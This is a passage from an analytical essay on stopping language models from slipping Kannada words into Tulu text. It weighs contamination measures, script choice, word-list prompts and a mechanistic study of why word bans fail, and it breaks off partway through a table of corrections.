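A reply with one Kannada word and a reply written entirely in Kannada both count as one contaminated reply. The rate therefore says little about how often the model chose a wrong word. A rough conversion is possible if one assumes that each of the 50 watchlist words has the same chance *p* of appearing in a reply, independently of the others. The contamination rate C is then the chance that at least one of them appears:

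C = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

Solving for *p* gives the failure rate per word:

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/50)

| Prompt | Contaminated replies | Implied failure rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Tulu only | 80% | 3.2% |
| With grammar notes | 28% | 0.65% |
| With grammar notes and list | 12% | 0.26% |
| Full prompt | 5% | 0.10% |

With 50 words to avoid, a contamination rate of 80% requires each word to appear in only about one reply in 31. Getting the rate to zero is hard, because a model that avoids each word 99.9% of the time still produces a contaminated reply about once in 20, a rate of 5%.

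The assumptions are unrealistic, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. "I" comes up in conversation far more than most words, and a model that has used Kannada once is likely to keep using it. If failures cluster, the contaminated replies contain more Kannada than the calculation implies. The rate also depends on length, since a shorter reply has fewer places for a Kannada word to appear. A prompt that made replies shorter would therefore lower contamination even if the model remained just as likely to choose a Kannada word over a Tulu one.

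The sample is small as well. If each rate comes from one reply to each of the 100 questions, an observed 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, and an observed 12% with roughly 7% to 20%. Devadiga and Chopra give a much narrower range for the full prompt, 4.1% to 6.3%, but they got it by running the test five times with different random seeds. This captures random variation in the model's replies but not the effect of choosing different questions. The fall from 80% is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 12% to 5% is less certain.

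A more serious problem is that the watchlist appears to be the same list of words the model is prompted to avoid. For the first two prompts, which contain no list, the watchlist is a reasonable sample of Kannada interference. Once the prompt includes those words, the contamination rate mainly measures whether the model avoided them. A model could avoid all 50, fill its reply with other Kannada words, and still have a contamination rate of zero. Devadiga and Chopra acknowledge that the measure misses Kannada words outside the list, Kannada endings, and Tulu words arranged in Kannada sentence patterns.

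It is unclear how many words the prompt listed. The study describes 50 Kannada words with Tulu substitutes, but the sample of the third prompt in its appendix has only 15 pairs, labelled as the most common violations. If the prompt included only those 15, the other 35 words on the watchlist could show whether the ban also reduced the use of words it did not name. The published rates do not separate the two groups. A cleaner test would put a random half of the words in the prompt and measure how often the model used the other half.

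The measure also doesn't check whether the replacement is good Tulu. For "what", the list replaces Kannada *yenu* with *yena*, while the sentences by Shetty and colleagues use *dada*. This may be a difference of dialect or a mistake in the list, but a reply with *yena* passes either way. For "you", Kannada has a singular and a plural word, while Tulu has a singular *ee*, a plural *nikulu* and a formal *eeru*, according to Narayanan and Aepli. The list replaces the Kannada singular *nīnu* with *Ir*, which appears to be the formal word. If so, a model that followed the list would use the formal word even when speaking to a child.

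The share of replies containing Kannada words stayed between 5% and 7% as the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0. If most of the remaining Kannada words had been improbable words picked by chance, a low temperature should have removed many of them. The stable rate fits better with the model giving the Kannada word a higher probability than the Tulu one in those places. Qwen3-8B similarly favored the wrong language at more than half of its confusion points. But 5% and 7% differ by only two replies in 100, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

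### What the native speakers found

Three native speakers rated 150 replies and found contamination of 5% to 7%, about the same as the automatic check. Their ratings are the best evidence that the replies were mostly Tulu, because speakers can notice Kannada words that aren't on any watchlist. The ratings also make it unlikely that the models switched to other Kannada words in large numbers.

However, the ratings cover only the full prompt. Without ratings for the same prompt minus its list, we can't tell how much purer the list made the Tulu sound to speakers. The raters were also university-educated city dwellers. Devadiga and Chopra compared two regions and found no meaningful difference in contamination or grammar, but both regions are in the coastal dialect area. Tulu speakers also commonly use Kannada loanwords, so a rater may accept a word that a stricter one would reject.

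The speakers also noticed problems that the contamination rate does not measure. Gemini's fluency averaged 3.6 out of 5, and the replies often sounded translated. In a quarter of the observed errors, the wording was too formal or too informal for the situation. The list's entry for "you" could have caused some of these. Devadiga and Chopra advise against using the method in schools, courts or healthcare because about 15% of the outputs contained errors.

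### The false-grammar test

A prompt might help simply because it is long and full of Tulu, whether or not the model applies its rules. To test this, Devadiga and Chopra gave Gemini a version of the prompt with deliberately wrong grammar. They swapped the endings for direct and indirect objects, reversed the gender agreement and put errors into the verb tables, but kept the prohibited-word list.

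| Measure | Correct grammar | False grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical accuracy | 85% | 38% |
| Contaminated replies | 5% | 32% |
| Vocabulary score | 92% | 71% |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The 47-point fall in accuracy is good evidence that Gemini used the rules. A model that ignored them would have scored about the same with either version, but applying the false rules would cause errors.

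The rise in contamination is more surprising, because none of the changes required a Kannada pronoun or question word and the prompt still prohibited them. Contamination rose more than sixfold, to well above the roughly 11% that Devadiga and Chopra report for the full prompt without grammar notes. By that figure, false notes apparently did more harm than missing ones. The model may have fallen back on the Kannada it had learned in training because the false notes contradicted the rest of the prompt, including any correct examples, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

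The result shows that a word list can lose much of its effect when other parts of the prompt change, even if its own wording stays the same. Because contamination stayed below 35%, Devadiga and Chopra argue instead that models give the list priority when it conflicts with the grammar rules. But the false rules and the list did not really conflict. A model could swap two case endings and still write *yān*, so the test could not show which instruction takes priority.

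### Kannada script and Latin letters

Tulu speakers today mostly write their language in Kannada script, because the older Tigalari script has fallen out of use. Devadiga and Chopra chose Latin letters instead, apparently because, in their comparison of scripts, 88% of the models' replies in Kannada script were contaminated.

This is plausible, since a model's training data contains Kannada script almost entirely in Kannada text. After a few letters in that script, the most likely continuation is a Kannada word. Devadiga and Chopra also point to tokenization, the way software splits text into units for the model. They report 1.4 tokens per word for the more compact form of writing and 3.2 for the other, and a correlation of 0.78 between compactness and the reduction in contamination. But changing the script changes much more than the number of tokens, so the correlation cannot show that tokenization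 caused the reduction.

The size of the effect is doubtful because the figures are inconsistent. The 88% is reported as 176 of 200 replies, but under the study's design that condition should contain 50. The 200 also cannot be the total for four conditions of 50 replies each, because a single condition could then supply at most 50 of the 176 contaminated replies.

The script table is also hard to interpret because its best row is identical to the result for the full system. If every row used the full prompt, switching from Latin letters to Kannada script raised contamination from 5% to 88%. That is higher than the 80% measured in Latin letters with no grammar notes and no list, so the rest of the prompt would have been useless in Kannada script. If the rows used a simpler prompt, the best one should not match the full system. The table supports the claim that Kannada script makes interference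 worse, but not an estimate of how much.

Kannada script has the opposite effect when models read Tulu. Shetty and colleagues had three models sort their 60 Tulu sentences into eight legal categories, such as housing or employment. Random guessing would get 12.5% right, and always choosing the most common category would get 25%.

| Model | Correct in Kannada script | Correct in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
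| Llama3 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Hex-1 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| Sarvam | 48.3% | 33.3% |

Developers trained Hex-1 and Sarvam with a focus on Indian languages, including Kannada, which Llama3 did not officially support. All three models did better with Kannada script, although the difference for Sarvam was not statistically significant. Tamil script (16.7% correct) and Malayalam script (21.7%) didn't help Llama3 nearly as much. Shetty and colleagues therefore suspect that the models read Tulu as a form of Kannada, which works when the two languages share the important words.

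A model's tendency to treat Tulu as Kannada could explain both results. It would help the model interpret Tulu sentences but cause it to produce Kannada when it writes. A system might therefore do best if it accepted questions in Kannada script and answered in Latin letters, though neither study tested this. Tulu speakers would also have to read their language in a script that most of them do not use for it, and Devadiga and Chopra say that Tulu speakers should choose the script.

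## Forbidding a word and supplying its replacement

Each entry in the Tulu list pairs a prohibited Kannada word with its Tulu replacement. The list could reduce Kannada in the model's output in four ways. The prohibition may lower the probability of the Kannada word *naanu*, and the substitute may teach the model the Tulu word *yān*. A block of Tulu words may also make it clearer which language the user wants, and it shows the model how to spell Tulu in Latin letters.

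Spelling may affect how often a model uses forbidden words. When Devadiga and Chopra compared ways of writing Tulu, 48% of replies in ordinary, inconsistent Latin spelling contained Kannada words, against 5% in their standardised spelling. These figures come from the same doubtful comparison as the 88% for Kannada script, so they are weak evidence of the gap's size. The standardised spelling could also hide some Kannada words from the count. It marks long vowels with a bar, so a model that applied it to the Kannada word for "I" would write *nānu*, but the list bans *naanu*. A check for *naanu* could miss this unless the software treats the two forms as one word.

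### An experiment that would separate the four effects

Deleting the list removes all four effects together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the list's benefit of 12 to 20 points. It would be better to compare four versions of the same prompt, one with no list, one with only prohibitions ("never write *naanu*"), one with only substitutes ("the Tulu word for 'I' is *yān*"), and one with both. The lists would include only half of the word pairs, chosen at random. The researchers would score every pair, including those left out, by recording whether the model used the Kannada word, the Tulu word or something else wherever a reply needed one of these words.

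The "something else" is important, as the earlier invented example with three candidates shows. If a prohibition again lowers the logit of *naanu* by 4 and a substitute raises that of *yān* by 4, the four prompts give these probabilities:

| Prompt | *naanu* | *yān* | English "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71% | 4% | 26% |
| Prohibition only | 4% | 11% | 84% |
| Substitute only | 24% | 67% | 9% |
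| Both | 0.6% | 88% | 12% |

A count of Kannada words would rank the prohibition well ahead of the substitute, although the substitute produces six times as much Tulu.

The four explanations predict different results:

| If the list works mainly by | Listed words | Unlisted words |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the banned word | Kannada falls wherever there is a prohibition; Tulu gains only if the model already has the word | No change |
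| Supplying the substitute | Tulu rises wherever there is a substitute, and adding the prohibition changes little | No change |
| Signalling the language | Tulu rises with either kind of list | Tulu rises about as much |
| Showing the spelling | Tulu rises wherever there is a substitute | Tulu rises wherever there is a substitute |

With a prompt that lists only the substitutes, it would be hard to tell whether they work by signalling that the output should be in Tulu or by showing the model the standardised spellings. Repeating the test with inconsistently spelled substitutes would help separate the two effects, because the words would still be recognisable as Tulu but would no longer show the standardised spellings.

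The column for unlisted words has the most practical value. If the effect spreads to them, a short list can clean up a whole text; otherwise, the prompt writer has to think of every word. Devadiga and Chopra admit that they don't know whether it spreads, and they suggest comparing the logits of common Tulu and Kannada phrases to find out. Their explanation, that the list works because it names the exact word to avoid and the exact word to use, seems to predict an effect mostly limited to the listed words.

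### What other studies show about the parts

Other studies have tested parts of this design in different languages and tasks. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested prohibitions without replacements on 2,500 English prompts and found that forbidding a word usually lowers its probability, but less reliably when the word would otherwise be very likely.

The closest thing to a substitutes-only prompt comes from a study of Southeast Asian languages, *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three commercial models three sample texts and 300 dictionary words with their meanings, and asked for a new sentence or paragraph. They didn't forbid words from other languages, and they told the models to use the dictionary words only where they fitted. They then measured the share of output words missing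 from the language's dictionary.

| Language | Request only | With sample texts | With sample texts and 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 25.2% | 20.0% | 9.0% |
| Minangkabau | 37.0% | 22.1% | 6.4% |
| Acehnese | 41.3% | 31.5% | 6.4% |
| Hitu | 83.6% | 60.9% | 6.0% |

These figures overstate the word list's benefit, because the dictionary that supplied the 300 words was also used to score the results. The dictionary for Hitu, a small language of the Maluku Islands in Indonesia, has only 1,347 entries, so some real Hitu words presumably counted as foreign in the first two columns. To avoid this problem, two native speakers of each language also rated the texts for fluency, without knowing which prompt had produced them. For five-word Hitu sentences, the average rose from 2.3 out of 5 with sample texts alone to 3.4 with the word list, and for Acehnese it rose from 3.6 to 4.3. Supplying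 words can apparently remove much of the interference without any ban.

Models can follow a word pair even without an instruction to use it. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings, for example by stating that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences into English. With only a dictionary entry, 82.0% of the translations used the new meaning. Adding an instruction to follow the entry even when it contradicted standard Mandarin raised this only to 84.5%. When the models were told to ignore the entry, 59.7% of the translations still used the new meaning.

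The learned meanings still had some effect, though. Averaged over all the prompts, the models adopted the new meaning for 79.0% of rare words and 70.9% of common ones. The effect of the instruction also varied by model. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.5 never used a meaning it was told to ignore, whereas two Qwen3 models used the supplied meanings almost every time, whatever the instruction.

Tulu is harder for two reasons. First, the supplied word is unfamiliar, whereas the Mandarin experiment supplied "apple", which every model can write. Second, in translation the source text contains the word that the entry defines, so attention can easily find the entry. A model writing freely in Tulu has no such cue when it needs *yān*.

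Sometimes naming the language is enough. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, asked models to translate English either into "Arabic" or into a named dialect. Naming the dialect raised GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score against Egyptian translations from 6.0 to 23.6, and its Syrian score from 4.8 to 20.8. The model was given no dialect words, so it must already have known them. But naming the dialect can also fail. In a manual check of 100 Egyptian translations, EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 out of 100 for meaning but only 36.4 for dialect, even though the prompt asked for Egyptian. Several other models also fell back on Modern Standard Arabic.

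### Disobedience or ignorance

A Kannada word in a Tulu reply doesn't show whether the model had learned the Tulu word. It may have learned the word and still given the Kannada one a higher score, which looks like disobedience, or it may not have learned the word at all. There is no sharp line between the two cases, because both are gaps between logits, but a ban affects them differently. A ban that lowers the Kannada word's logit by 4 is enough to close the gap of 3 in the earlier example, but if the gap is 12, the Kannada word keeps 99.97% of the probability shared between the two words. A much stronger ban would probably just make the model produce some third word that it has learned.

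The clearest evidence that models don't know dialect words comes from the German city of Mainz. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect, which gave them 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German. They showed 12 open models a definition and asked for the dialect word, such as *Schimmes* for "hunger". On the 1,851 test words, the models averaged 0.56% correct. The best, GPT-OSS 120B, got 28 words right, or 1.51%. The average on the same task in English was 58.77%.

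Some of these failures may be unfair to the models, because an answer had to match the dictionary's spelling exactly and the dialect has no fixed spelling. Even its name has two forms, *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*. A local dictionary also tends to collect colourful and unusual words, so the test is a weaker measure of everyday vocabulary. But the models mostly did not know these words. Bui and colleagues also gave them the dialect words and asked for definitions, so spelling could not make a good answer wrong. The best model, Llama-3.3 70B, got 6.27% right, compared with an average of 86.89% for English.

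Bui and colleagues then tried to help Llama-3.3 70B in two ways. They put sample pairs of words and definitions in the prompt, or they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, use 250 pairs to work out general rules, such as typical sound changes between the dialect and Standard German.

| Help in the prompt | Correct dialect word | Correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03% | 6.27% |
| Sample pairs (best method) | 1.24% | 9.24% |
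| Extracted rules | 0.76% | 8.37% |

Both kinds of help significantly improved the definitions, but neither made a significant difference to producing the words. One would expect this if the missing words are arbitrary. A rule about sound correspondences can help a reader trace a dialect word back to its German relative, but no rule leads from "hunger" to *Schimmes*, so for vocabulary like this a list can only help with the words on it.

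*Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* tested lexicon hints on labelling rather than writing. Three models had to decide whether a word in a news sentence was native Luxembourgish or a loan from French, German or English. Without help they were right 25% to 35% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A general list of 19 borrowing patterns found in Luxembourgish raised accuracy only to 30% to 36%, while hints about the particular word raised it to between 71% and 81%. These word-specific hints often nearly gave away the answer, since they could include the word's donor language.

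Supplying words that a model lacks can greatly improve its writing. When asked for a five-word sentence in Hitu, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. When given the sample texts and 300 words from Sinanta and colleagues, it wrote a sentence that speakers gave full marks for fluency. This is a single selected example, but it is consistent with the average results.

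In Arabic, the problem looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a lack of vocabulary, at least for the stronger models, since naming the dialect was enough to get them to use its words. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) had already found that models translated out of Arabic dialects better than into them, and that most of their failed replies were in the standard language. But good comprehension doesn't prove that the local words have been learned, because a model can process much of a dialect as if it were the standard language, just as models seem to process Tulu as a form of Kannada.

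Tulu probably involves both problems. *Naanu* persisted after the grammar notes had supplied *yān*, so a lack of vocabulary cannot fully explain that error. It may fully explain errors with rarer words that appear nowhere in the prompt. A simple check would be to ask a model for the Tulu word on its own before asking for a conversation. If it gives *yān* in isolation but writes *naanu* in a sentence, it can produce the Tulu word, and prohibiting *naanu* could help.

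### Telling the model what to do when it has no word

A prompt that bans words can also give the model an alternative for when it lacks the right word. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, tried this in Hausa, which has at least 80 million speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe, which has about two million in Benin. Some of their prompts supplied Hausa or Fongbe words for the model to use. Others forbade switching to English or French and told the model to describe a concept in other words if it lacked the right one.

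The results don't show which approach worked better. Adjovi and colleagues put both in a single category of 25 "constrained" prompts per language, along with prompts that set a length, a structure or a technical topic. The sample prompt that supplies words also forbids the colonial language, so even separate figures would not have given a clean comparison.

As a group, the constrained prompts helped with Fongbe. A language-identification program recognised 88% of GPT-4o Mini's constrained answers as Fongbe, compared with 32% to 60% for the other five types of task, such as dialogues and stories. About 25% of the sentences in the constrained answers were in another language, compared with 50% to 66% in the other tasks. In Hausa, the same model scored 100% on every type of task, so the constraints could not raise its score.

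The constrained prompts produced cleaner but shorter Fongbe answers. GPT-4o Mini's constrained answers averaged 78 words, while its other answers averaged 90 to 157. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% on the constrained prompts, but only five of its 25 answers reached the minimum length of 20 tokens. No Fongbe speaker checked the texts, and the program could not detect whether they made sense. Text that repeats the same few Fongbe words may therefore pass as fluent on this measure.

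### Loanwords that speakers accept

The native speakers in the Tulu study judged 68% of the loanwords for modern things, such as "computer", "internet" and "mobile", natural or appropriate, whether they came from English or Kannada. They consistently rejected Kannada words for basic ideas that have a clear Tulu equivalent, such as *naanu* for "I". But they did not accept the other 32% of modern loanwords, so a simple rule about old and new vocabulary would not settle every case.

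A blanket ban such as "use no Kannada words" doesn't make this distinction. Banning *naanu* pushes the model towards a Tulu word that speakers prefer. But a word like "computer" may have no established Tulu equivalent, so the model has to invent one, describe the object at length or pick a wrong word. The ban also covers everyday words such as *kelasa* ("work") that Tulu shares with Kannada.

Models are also bad at identifying the words such a ban covers. In *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025) asked three models to pick out the loanwords in sentences from ten languages. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed loanwords and words wrongly marked as loanwords. The models often mistook names such as NASA for loanwords. When the prompt explained the difference between a loanword and a switch into another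 language, OpenAI's model wrongly treated *deal*, an ordinary loanword in French, as a switch into English. In the Luxembourgish test, the models recognised only 35% to 64% of native words as native, even with word-specific hints, and the largest model did worst. A model that tried to remove every loanword could therefore also remove native words.

Even correct native words can make a text worse. Sinanta and colleagues' word lists lowered the fluency rating of Vietnamese paragraphs to 3.5 out of 5, from 4.7 with a bare request. Speakers explained that some of the dictionary's words were valid but uncommon, and that more familiar ones were missing. Javanese texts also got worse, apparently because the dictionary mainly represented the variety spoken in Yogyakarta and the rater spoke another. A list that bans *naanu* and allows "computer" avoids the worst of these problems, but a speaker of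 the language has to choose its words.

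## Why bans fail more often on words the model strongly expects

Even on a well-chosen list, a ban seems more likely to fail for a word the model would almost certainly have written than for one it would rarely have used. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana measured how well a word's baseline probability, P0, predicts such failures, then looked inside the model for the cause. The first version, from January 2026, contained serious errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version of 26 November.

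### Measuring P0 and violations

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,500 English prompts that each ask for one word. Some stop just before the end of an idiom, as in "Don't count your chickens before they", where the target word is "hatch". Others ask for a fact, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or for common sense, such as what scissors do to paper. For the creative prompts, Rana chose the target first and had another language model write a prompt that leads to it. Rana gave the model every prompt both on its own and with an instruction not to use the target word.

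The study calls P0 "semantic pressure". A model can write "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space in front, so the calculation adds up the possible spellings *v*:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The second factor is the chance that the word stops there, with a space, punctuation mark or other symbol coming next instead of more letters or digits. Without it, "Parisian" would count towards "Paris". P1 is the same sum with the ban in the prompt.

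With the ban in place, the model answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 40,000 sampled answers. It used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90%, so a banned word far down the ranking could not appear. Rana also recorded the greedy answer to each prompt and counted the ban as having failed if that answer used the banned word. The ban failed on 624 prompts and succeeded on 1,876.

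### The violation curve

To relate violations to P0, Rana fitted a logistic curve to the sampled answers:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)

Here σ is the sigmoid, so the expression in brackets is the log-odds of a violation. At a P0 of 0.1, the log-odds are −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. The rate rises to 17% at a P0 of 0.5 (log-odds −1.57) and 39% at 0.9 (log-odds −0.47).

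| P0 | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The curve matches the overall rise but is smoother than the data. The observed rate hardly changes between a P0 of 0.4 and 0.8, then doubles. In the highest range, the observed rate is 44%, while the curve gives 39% at a P0 of 0.9. The curve reaches 44% at 0.98, so the difference may only mean that most prompts in this range have a P0 close to 1.

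Even when P0 is exactly 1, meaning the model was certain to write the word without a ban, the curve predicts violations in only 45% of answers. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so P0 predicts the average success of a long list much better than it predicts whether the ban on any one word will work.

### Where the ban has the largest effect

A high failure rate doesn't mean that the ban had little effect. To see how much it changed, one has to compare P0 with P1. Rana reports the average fall separately for successes and failures, and weighting these by the number of prompts gives the average effect of the ban. The result is a derivation from the study's group means, not a figure that Rana reports. In the highest range of P0, the word's probability fell by 0.90 on average in the 465 successes and by about 0.20 in the 438 failures:

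(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.20) / 903 ≈ 0.56

In the lowest range, the same calculation gives almost zero. When the ban succeeded, the word's probability could fall only a little because it was already low. In the few failures, the ban raised the word's probability, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

Bans therefore help most with words the model strongly expects, because only those words have much probability to remove. Most failures also involve these words. The highest range contains 36% of the prompts but 70% of the failures. A company that tested its list on words the model seldom uses would see about 95% compliance, but it would have seen nearly all of that without the list.

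In 40% of the 624 failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the word was still the model's first choice. In another 33%, the probability fell by 0.1 or less, and in the remaining 27% it rose. The probability also rose in 13% of successes, so a rise is a risk factor rather than a sure sign of failure.

### Looking for the failure inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the hidden state. Rana used three methods to find where in this sequence the ban succeeds or fails.

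The logit lens, a simpler version of the TunedLens that Nie and colleagues used, applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The target's first token gained most of its probability only in the late layers, and its probability in successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27. In high-P0 successes, the ban lowered the first token's probability from 0.93 to 0.22. The probability of the whole word fell more, by 0.90, presumably because other words can begin with the same token.

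The lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model goes on to use, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens*, an interface that lets non-experts try these methods. For example, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

The second method, direct logit attribution, splits a token's final logit into the amounts that each attention and feed-forward part contributed. At layer 27, with the ban in place and P0 at 0.8 or more, the averages were:

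| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Failure | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

In both successes and failures, attention pushed against the banned word and the feed-forward part pushed towards it. The layer's total push was 3.2 logits higher in failures, and the feed-forward part accounted for 87% of that difference. Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions, so the failures don't seem to come from prompts on which this layer already favoured the word unusually strongly.

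These numbers can make a layer's contribution look more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they prefer to compare the logits of two rival answers. A feed-forward contribution of +12.43 to "hatch" might come with a similar increase for other verbs, in which case it would explain less than it seems to. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later layers in a small four-layer model erased some of what earlier ones had written, so an early contribution can look important even if little of it survives. This is less of a concern for layer 27, which is the last layer.

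### What activation patching adds

Both of these methods only observe the model, while activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this by taking the hidden state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserting it while the model processes a prompt about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the inserted state was enough to cause the change.

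Rana copied states from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the model chooses its answer. The test covered 250 prompts, half of them failures, with 50 from each range of P0. The table gives the change in the probability of the target's first token.

| Outcome with the ban | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
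|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Less than 0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failure | Less than 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

In successes, inserting the ban-free state brought the forbidden word back only when it was inserted after the last layer. The +0.38 there, at layer 27, is expected because that hidden state fully determines the prediction, so replacing it reproduces the answer without the ban. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative. The last two layers removed at least four-fifths of the probability again, although the state they received had never been exposed to the ban. They could do this because attention still gave them access to the instruction earlier in the prompt. Much of the suppression thus seems to happen in these two layers.

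In failures, using the ban-free state made the forbidden word less likely, which means the ban had raised its probability. Rana takes this as a sign of priming. But the test sampled equally from all ranges of P0, whereas 70% of all failures have a P0 of at least 0.8. It therefore greatly overrepresents low-P0 failures, in which the ban typically raises the word's probability. The ban raised the word's probability in only 27% of all failures.

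Inserting only the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounts for the whole effect. Because Rana did not patch the feed-forward parts separately, the evidence that they cause failures remains indirect.

Attention does not play the same role in every model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, one of them from the Qwen2.5 family, on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models favoured the right completion in only 45% to 58% of cases. Yet adding "not" moved the log-odds in the right direction more than 95% of the time, so the word did affect their predictions. Stopping attention from bringing in information from a middle-to-late layer onwards raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 57.6% to 65.4%. Attention was promoting the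 wrong answer there, while in Rana's last layers it worked against the banned word.

The two results may be compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found the harmful attention around layer 17 of 32, and the layers near the end made little difference. Completing a negated description is also a different task from obeying a ban. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which did study bans, also traced the amplification of forbidden words to attention heads in the middle layers. The common finding is that a model can register a negation and then partly undo its effect, but where this happens may depend on the model and the task.

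### Does a ban act as a fixed push?

The invented example of *naanu* and *yān* treated a ban as a fixed push that lowers the forbidden word's logit by 2 or 4, whatever its starting point. As a general rule, this would mean:

log-odds with the ban = log-odds without it + s

where *s* is the same negative number for every prompt. The idea has a basis in how these networks work. Because the hidden state is a sum of what the layers contribute, effects tend to add up in logits, as Heimersheim and Nanda note.

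Adding up the separate influences on a model's output has predicted its behavior well in other research. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) got Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes-or-no questions in the manner of a given personality by putting up to 128 sample answers in the prompt and adding a vector to the hidden states. A formula that added both effects to the starting log-odds predicted the model's answers with a correlation of 0.98. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in Rana's study.

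The violation rates offer a rough test of whether word bans follow the same rule. A push of −1.3 reproduces the observed rate in the middle range of P0. Applied to the midpoints of the other ranges, it predicts:

| Middle of the range of P0 | Fixed push of −1.3 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 44% |

The actual rates rise much more slowly. A larger shift of −2.4 would fit the top range but predict only 8% in the middle. On average, then, the ban lowers the log-odds more when the word starts out more likely, even though it also fails more often on those words.

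One possible reason is that the ban weakens the model's original preference as well as pushing against it, as new evidence did in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the five ranges here has a slope of about 0.6, within the range of weights they measured. But the fit uses the midpoint of each range, which only roughly approximates the real values of P0, and averaging over prompts where the ban pushes with very different strength would also flatten the curve.

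Comparing successes with failures shows that the push against a banned word is not fixed. In high-P0 successes, the first token's probability falls from 0.93 to 0.22, a drop of 3.9 in log-odds. In high-P0 failures the drop is only about 0.9, which would take a word from 0.93 to no lower than 0.84. The whole-word figures agree, since a fall of 0.90 in probability requires a log-odds drop of at least 5.9. These drops are approximate because they come from group averages, but a fixed push would make them equal in both groups, and no plausible error in the averages could account for a difference this large. A reduced weight on the old preference can't explain the difference either, because it would affect two prompts with the same starting odds equally.

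Part of the gap follows from the definition of failure. A prompt counts as a failure only if the banned word remains the likeliest answer, so prompts on which the ban has a large effect tend to be counted as successes. Suppose there are only two candidate words, every prompt starts with log-odds of 3 for the banned word, and the ban shifts those log-odds by an amount distributed evenly between 0 and −6. The ban succeeds whenever the shift goes beyond −3, so the average shift is −4.5 for successes and −1.5 for failures. That gap of 3 is as large as the real one, although these invented prompts don't fall into two types. Rana compared prompts within the same range of P0 and found that the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. Rana acknowledges that this comparison removes the influence of P0 but not the effect of sorting prompts by outcome.

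Researchers have not yet explained why a ban strongly suppresses a word in one prompt and only weakly in another when the model was equally sure of the word in both. The larger feed-forward contribution shows where the weak suppression arises, but not why. One possible reason is that some prompts offer fewer alternatives to the banned word. A ban on "hatch" leaves no good ending for the proverb, while a ban on a common adjective usually leaves several synonyms. Zhou and colleagues found that models handle "not" mainly by promoting something else. For example, when a substance was described as not a gas, attention in the middle layers promoted "solid". Models promoted alternatives like this in more than 80% of the examples, and directly suppressed the negated idea in just over 30%.

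If bans work the same way, they should be weaker where the model has no alternative to promote. How probability is divided among the alternatives would matter too. A banned word with a remaining probability of 20% is still the greedy answer if the other 80% is spread thinly across dozens of words, but not if a single alternative has 50%. Rana's data could test this, because the model's second choice without the ban is easy to compute for every prompt.

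### The corrections and the remaining limits

The errors in the first version affected almost every part of the analysis.

| Error in the first version | Likely consequence |
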